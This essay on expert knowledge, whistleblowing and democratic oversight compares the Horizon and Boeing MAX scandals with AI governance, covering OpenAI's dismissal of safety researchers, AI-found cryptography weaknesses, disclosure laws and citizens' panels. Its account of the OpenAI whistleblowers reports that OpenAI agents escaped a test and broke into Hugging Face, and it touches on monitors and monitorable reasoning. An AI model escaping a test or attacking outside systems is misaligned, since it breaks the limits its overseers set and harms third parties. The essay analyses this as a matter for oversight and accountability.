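Contracts kept people at the Post Office from looking for faults. Fujitsu's contract covered only a limited number of requests each year for detailed branch records, and the Post Office had to pay for more. The Post Office also treated its contract with subpostmasters as making them liable for any shortfall, so it had little reason to find the cause. In 2019 the court ruled that the Post Office had to show that a subpostmaster was at fault. But in a 2024 survey for the inquiry, more than half of current subpostmasters reported an unexplained discrepancy in the past year, and many still covered shortfalls with their own money.

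Boeing had a strong financial incentive to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, and describing MCAS as important new software would have made that requirement more likely. One way to counter such incentives is to pay people who speak up. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers, and such cases are common in health care. In a 2010 study of large corporate frauds, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees brought 41% of the health care cases to light, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap is large, though health care may differ in other ways. A reward based on recovered money would pay nothing to an engineer who reports a danger before any money has been lost.

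Hierarchy also discouraged people from reporting problems. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% said they had seen signs of undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A direct line to the regulator helps, but employees who use it still work for the company they reported and may fear retaliation. Internal hotlines can help too. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied hotline records from more than 900 American companies and found that those whose staff made more reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that staff don't trust the hotline.

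The burden of proof often fell on the people who had the least information. The subpostmasters had to find evidence against Horizon, a system whose records they could not see. After the second MAX crash, other countries grounded the aircraft while the FAA said it had no basis to do so. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March. In the Horizon litigation, forcing the Post Office to disclose the error log worked very well. But there were hundreds of claimants with outside funding, and it is not yet clear whether one defendant with a legal aid lawyer could make good use of the same documents.

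### How much carries over to AI

Once experts had Horizon's records, they could trace many shortfalls to particular bugs. Boeing's engineers could say exactly what MCAS would do with a bad sensor reading. A large AI model's makers can explain its behaviour only in part, so they usually can't trace an error to a particular fault or say exactly what the model will do with a bad input.

Disclosure is still very useful. An AI company's incident records and failed tests are its equivalent of Fujitsu's error log, and an AI agent's logs can show which files it opened and which computers it attacked, even if nobody can fully explain why. A court would need the company to keep these logs and the version of the model that produced them. If the company has deleted both before the trial, an expert has very little to examine.

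The presumption that a computer was working properly makes even less sense for AI. A program that reads scans and misses one tumour in ten may be working exactly as its maker said it would. A court needs to know how often the program is wrong in cases like the one before it, and nobody can work that out just from knowing that it was running and had no bugs.

Boeing could have told the FAA about the change to MCAS in one sentence, but an AI company that retrains a model may change thousands of the model's behaviours and know about only some of them. Any rule that requires companies to tell a regulator about changes should therefore require them to run the same tests before and after retraining and report all the results, including those that got worse.

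### Whistleblowing as a last resort

A specialist whose warnings have no effect inside a company can take them outside it. Roll did this in 2015, when he told the BBC that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office still fought the subpostmasters in court for years. Of the employee whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

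Specialists who want to stay free to criticise an AI company may have to risk a great deal of money. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it.

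California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees for warning state or federal authorities, or certain people inside the company, about a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

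California's protections for AI whistleblowers have large gaps. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the law's coverage, mainly to staff who assess or manage the most serious risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have no protection. The law also covers only dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An employee who knew that a model might break into another company's servers could easily have doubted that this met the threshold.

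Sayidali and colleagues prefer a federal bill that would cover any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, though senators had also proposed a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Since August 2026, European Union rules against retaliation have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act.

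### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times later reported that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, according to an excerpt of the report in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026).

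The executives had therefore heard the warning, but Congress had not. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October, saying its reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings. OpenAI has since run its new monitors on a replay of the breach and says they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead.

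The same letter concerned three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed around the start of October. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the breach. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking clear rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

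The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny going beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep models' reasoning easy to monitor, and they say he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI said it dismissed Wang because she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

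Later reports focused less on METR. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

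An outsider can't tell from this who is right. A leaker would use disappearing messages, but many people who care about privacy use them too. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone can break a company's rules while doing useful safety work. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, which a rival or a foreign government would want. But it has not published the evidence others would need to judge whether the dismissals were fair.

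The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitment. OpenAI later signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, in November. The effect on other employees is harder to see. An engineer who has watched a colleague lose his job after months of talking to METR may answer its questions more cautiously, and METR would not know what she left out.

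California's law would probably not protect her if she were more open with METR, because it is neither a public authority nor part of the company. OpenAI could fix much of this by writing down what its staff may tell each evaluator and naming someone who can quickly settle doubtful cases. The researchers asked for such clear rules in their letter. An employee who had followed the rules could cite them if the company later accused her of a leak.

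## Dividing decisions among specialists, officials and citizens

Even if OpenAI gave its engineers clear rules about what to tell METR, someone would still have to decide whether to sell a risky model. Specialists can estimate what the model might do, but their training doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept in exchange for its benefits. In a democracy that choice belongs to citizens, most of whom can't check the specialists' estimates.

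### Aims and means

*Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (Christiano, 2012) proposes a division of labour. Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, such as how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air. Specialists and politicians work out how to achieve those aims.

Citizens may be unable to tell whether specialists are serving their aims, just as a passenger who doesn't know the city can't tell whether the driver is taking a longer route to earn more. Christiano therefore adds the condition that specialists and politicians must faithfully pursue the citizens' aims, and suggests what could keep them faithful. Specialists have different politics, so they have a reason to expose one another's errors. Some people, such as ministers' advisers, understand part of the subject and can question the specialists on everyone else's behalf. Specialist opinion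 should also prevent politicians from basing a policy on a theory that practically no specialist believes.

These safeguards are weaker for AI. Political differences among specialists help little if nearly everyone who has examined a model works for the company that built it. Few ministers have an adviser who can follow even part of a safety evaluation. When specialists disagree as widely as Hinton and LeCun do, the filter rules out very little.

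### How much risk is acceptable?

Suppose a company wants to release a model that would help doctors but might also help someone make a weapon. Specialists estimate the probability *p* that the model is dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit *B*, and releasing a dangerous one does harm *H*. On average, release does more good than harm if

(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *H*, which means *p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*)

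If citizens think the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, the company should release the model only if the probability of harm, *p*, is below 1%. If they think it would be 999 times as large, the limit is 0.1%. A specialist who estimates *p* at 0.5% and calls the model "acceptably safe" has made the citizens' choice for them. She should report the 0.5%, say how unsure she is, and let people who answer to the public set the limit.

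Values also affect the estimate itself. More test runs can rule out rarer failures, but whether to stop at 300 runs or go on to 3,000 depends on how bad a missed danger would be compared with a few weeks' delay. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that scientists in every field have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Citizens care about means as well as ends. The company might halve the risk by having software read every user's conversations. A specialist could see this as a technical detail, but many users would consider it spying. Some citizens would also refuse even a tiny chance of catastrophe, whatever the average benefit. Specialists therefore need to offer several options and explain the trade-offs of each, because people often work out what they want only when they see what they would have to give up.

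A regulator could apply much of this by making companies state their risk estimate, the limit they used and who chose it. At present, a company's own managers usually choose the limit.

### The lattice results of November 2026

In November 2026, specialist knowledge about a discovery made by AI reached officials quickly. The discovery was in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank logins and private messages. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break much of the cryptography now in use, so NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen replacements known as post-quantum standards. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

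An unreleased Claude model found a new way for a quantum computer to attack some of these problems. Anthropic showed the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November, with proofs that a computer can check. The same day, a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). On 3 December, 17 days after the first disclosure, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. In the Horizon case, knowledge of the 2010 bug took about nine years to get from a meeting to a High Court judgment.

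Officials needed the panel because the result was easy to misread. With help from AI models, the panel estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Someone without the panel's expertise could have arrived at a much smaller number. For a fixed number of components, the attack takes *n*^O(log *n*) steps, where *n* is the size of each component, which is 256 in the standards. The O hides constants, and someone who ignored them would calculate *n*^(log₂ *n*), which is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴ steps. Large computing clusters can manage that many, so the standards would seem to be in serious trouble.

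The panel expected the attack to improve but still recommended moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far less effort. It advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support, to combine methods based on different mathematics, and to make each method easy to replace. A hospital's IT manager can follow this advice without understanding the mathematics of lattices.

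The panel was new. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported its creation on 29 November, a day before it published its verdict. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, had announced it but said it was independent of the company. The Cryptography Incident Review Group lists 21 members, mostly from universities, who serve in a personal capacity. According to Otto, its website does not explain how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority.

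Anthropic also chose who saw the results early. Letting factories choose their auditors ruined the audits in Gujarat, where hardly anyone else could check the readings. By contrast, any cryptographer could contradict the panel once Anthropic had published its proofs. Universities have many people who understand lattices, but few who know how companies train their best models.

NIST also had a public process for dealing with such findings and could change its standards. In July, Anthropic had used NIST's public forum to announce an AI-found attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that NIST was considering. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack cut the estimated work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, making it about 67 million times easier. The larger versions remained impractical to break. HAWK was not yet a standard, so NIST could still change or reject it.

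Publication was also easy to justify in the lattice case, since nobody has a quantum computer that could carry out the attack.

### The discoveries that nobody published

On 2 December the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones, issued a warning with two other government bodies. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they didn't say which cryptography was affected.

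At first it wasn't clear whether they meant the lattice results. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several methods that many websites use, without saying that anyone had broken or weakened them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that NIST's statement the next day seemed to cover only the published lattice research.

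Other people tried to work out what the NSA's warning meant. Soghoian describes how the head of Cloudflare, which helps run much of the web, advised people to assume that both of the web's main encryption methods were affected. The maintainer of a respected cryptography library studied which methods the NSA had flagged and inferred that ordinary computers might be able to attack one widely used type of cryptography. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warning.

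On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies are keeping their methods secret. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected, or whether the weaknesses are slight or fatal.

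There is a good reason for secrecy here, because publishing an attack on encryption that banks still use would help thieves. Even naming the method would tell attackers where to look. But a hospital manager has to decide whether to replace her systems this winter or next year. Waiting could expose patients' records, while Soghoian warns that rushing would cost more and could take down important systems. She can't compare these risks without knowing how serious the weakness is.

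She can still learn from what the companies are doing. Both have brought their upgrades forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. This is expensive, so they probably believe the upgrade is urgent, though not so urgent that it must happen this month.

The NSA's role also shows why Christiano insists on faithfulness. The agency breaks codes, so it may benefit from a weakness it is supposed to help fix. Soghoian writes that much of the cryptography community distrusts the NSA, and outsiders can't tell whether it already knew about these weaknesses.

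The government could let a few outside cryptographers read the findings and publish only their advice, including whether they think the official account is fair. As Soghoian understands it, some people outside government already know the details but have promised to keep them secret. The companies could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their findings now and the findings themselves once most systems are safe, so anyone could judge whether their warnings were accurate.

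### What companies must tell officials and the public

Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the cryptographic weaknesses promptly. The law also requires AI companies to disclose some information about their models.

| Rules | What officials receive | What the public receives | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from models used inside the company | Safety plans and a report on each new model | The attorney general, who can seek fines of up to $1 million |
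| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Safety plans and reports on models | The attorney general; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents on request; for the most advanced models, reports of serious incidents | A summary of the training data | The AI Office, which can demand access and fine companies; the European Commission can order a model off the market |
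| US federal testing framework | Voluntary access to top models up to 30 days before release | Very little | The federal government, by criteria it has not published |

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. This is sensible when companies have most of the expertise, but it works only if the government has people who can verify those claims.

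New York has only just started hiring them. Its new AI oversight office got its first full-time employee in September, less than four months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

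A narrow definition of a reportable incident can also keep officials uninformed. California's law mostly counts incidents that injure people or make a catastrophe more likely, so it did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) explains in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The EU's code of practice is broader and asks companies to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days. Officials who want to prevent disasters need to hear about near misses, before anyone has died.

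The public will learn less than officials do. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that incident reports in New York are exempt from the state's public records law. California exempts them too. Confidentiality may make companies more candid and keep useful details from attackers, but it also stops citizens from finding out when officials ignore a warning. California will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, which would be more useful if it included what officials did about each type of incident. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use, so that more than one government would read them.

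Citizens know least about the federal framework. The Information reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about it. The framework is officially voluntary, but a Lawfare analysis in October argued that it amounted to a licensing system. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which returned on 1 July. Officials may have had good reasons to intervene, but if nobody outside government knows what standard they apply, citizens can't tell whether it reflects the risks they would accept, and companies can't check whether officials treat their rivals the same way.

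California may go further. Its current audit laws don't require any developer to undergo an audit, as *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains, but in September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification and embedded auditors. His office announced its next steps in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

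### Specialists who work for the forum

Parliaments and courts can also employ their own specialists. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, so neither party could easily control it. Its reports usually set out several policies and their likely effects without recommending one, which is close to what Christiano wants specialists to do.

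The office could also contradict the government. In 1984 it published the physicist Ashton Carter's study of President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. Carter concluded that a near-perfect defence was so unlikely that national policy should not depend on it. The Pentagon wanted the study withdrawn, but the office had outside experts review it and stood by it. Congress would have found it much harder to question the Pentagon's specialists without its own.

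Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, after a new Republican majority promised to cut spending. Critics had also complained that its studies often took more than a year. That delay would be a serious problem for studies of AI, since companies would have replaced most of the models in a study before it came out. A new office would need to produce short briefings within days as well as longer studies, and it would need the legal right to see company records.

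American federal judges can appoint their own experts, though a survey in the early 1990s found that about four in five had never done so. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was handling thousands of claims that silicone breast implants had made women ill, appointed four scientists to review the evidence. Two years later they reported finding no good evidence that implants caused the diseases. Lawyers for both sides could question the scientists.

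A court-appointed expert has no client to please, but a judge who hears only that expert may rely too heavily on one opinion. The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment did better with two opposing advisers than with one, so a court should use its own expert to check the two sides' experts, not to replace them. In a case about an AI system, the court's expert could run the same model on the same inputs and report which side's account fits the results.

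In 1967 the engineer Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a more ambitious institution, which became known as the science court. Specialists on each side of a public dispute would argue and cross-examine one another in front of scientists from other fields. These judges would rule only on the facts, and politicians would decide what to do. In the 1970s Minnesota's governor suggested holding a science court on the health effects of a power line. It never took place, partly because the farmers who opposed the line also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed it, which was outside the court's scope.

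Zeynep Pamuk's *Politics and Expertise* (2021) revises the proposal by replacing the scientist judges with a jury of ordinary citizens, who would hear rival experts and then decide a question of policy. The jury would not have to pretend to settle the facts without relying on values. For an AI release, specialists from the company might defend its safety tests while outside evaluators challenged them, and the jury would decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

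An adversarial hearing can make a settled question look open, because it gives a view that hardly any specialists hold as much time as the view that nearly all of them hold. The organisers could reduce this danger by telling jurors how many specialists hold each view and how independently they reached it. Confidential evidence is harder to deal with, because a hearing is much less useful if jurors can't see the company's main evidence.

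### Citizens' panels

A citizens' jury is a small group of people, chosen to resemble the public, who hear evidence and discuss a question for several days. In 2019 researchers in Britain ran two such juries on whether AI should be accurate or explainable. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in 2021.

The two juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems. The most accurate could not explain its decisions, the least accurate could explain them fully, and the third was in between. The jurors heard from expert witnesses, including some who argued for accuracy and some for explanation, and then voted on which system they would prefer in four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, choosing job applicants, and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation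 programme.

In the two medical cases, jurors favoured accuracy over explanation. In the other two, they gave explanation at least as much weight as accuracy. They thought a rejected applicant could learn from the reasons, and that people could find and correct bias more easily if they could see how the system decided. Taken together, London's and Lazar's arguments lead to a similar conclusion.

The jurors' votes are a weak guide to what the country thinks. If the public were evenly split between two options, a randomly chosen jury of 18 would divide 12 to 6 or more unevenly almost a quarter of the time. The jurors' reasons are more useful, because a minister can ask whether they also apply to the decision in front of her.

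AI companies have started to take part in similar exercises. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a forum in which members of the public discussed how AI agents should behave, with companies including Meta and Microsoft involved. A company can learn from such a forum what informed users want, but it still chooses the questions and decides whether to act on the answers. A parliament that set up a panel could at least require the government to reply publicly.

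Citizens' panels depend heavily on the experts who brief them. The RSA (2019), a British charity that promotes public deliberation, asks who chooses these experts and how to stop them from taking over. In Equality by Lot's *Citizens' assemblies are open to manipulation* (2016), the researcher O'Malley recalls that the choice of experts in an earlier experiment was "highly significant". If an AI company picked the speakers for a panel on its own model, it could get the verdict it wanted without telling the panel anything false.

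The usual remedy is to invite experts who disagree and let the jurors question them. The British juries did this, and the evidence from debates suggests that it helps. But the organisers still decide which disagreement the jurors hear. Two experts may argue about accuracy and explanation while neither mentions that the hospital could hire more radiologists instead. Letting jurors call their own witnesses would help. Organisers could also test their influence by giving two juries different teams of experts. If both juries reached the same conclusion, the choice of experts probably mattered little. We can't infer this from the agreement between the Manchester and Coventry juries, because they followed the same design.

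Another objection to panels, from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, is that after five days of briefings, jurors no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble. Everyone else would then have to defer to them blindly, much as they now defer to specialists. Her book *Democracy without Shortcuts* (introduced in *Lafont*, Equality by Lot, 2020) criticises proposals that try to get around the public's ignorance instead of reducing it.

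This objection is strong against giving a panel the final say, but much weaker if the panel only advises and publishes its reasons, since other citizens can read them and disagree. Lafont herself sees a use for panels that challenge official decisions or start a public debate. A panel can't meet for five days every time a company finishes a new model, but it could meet once a year to recommend how much risk is acceptable and which benefits would justify it. Parliament could accept or change those limits. Specialists would then estimate whether each new model was within the limits, and a regulator would have to explain publicly any decision to release one that exceeded them.
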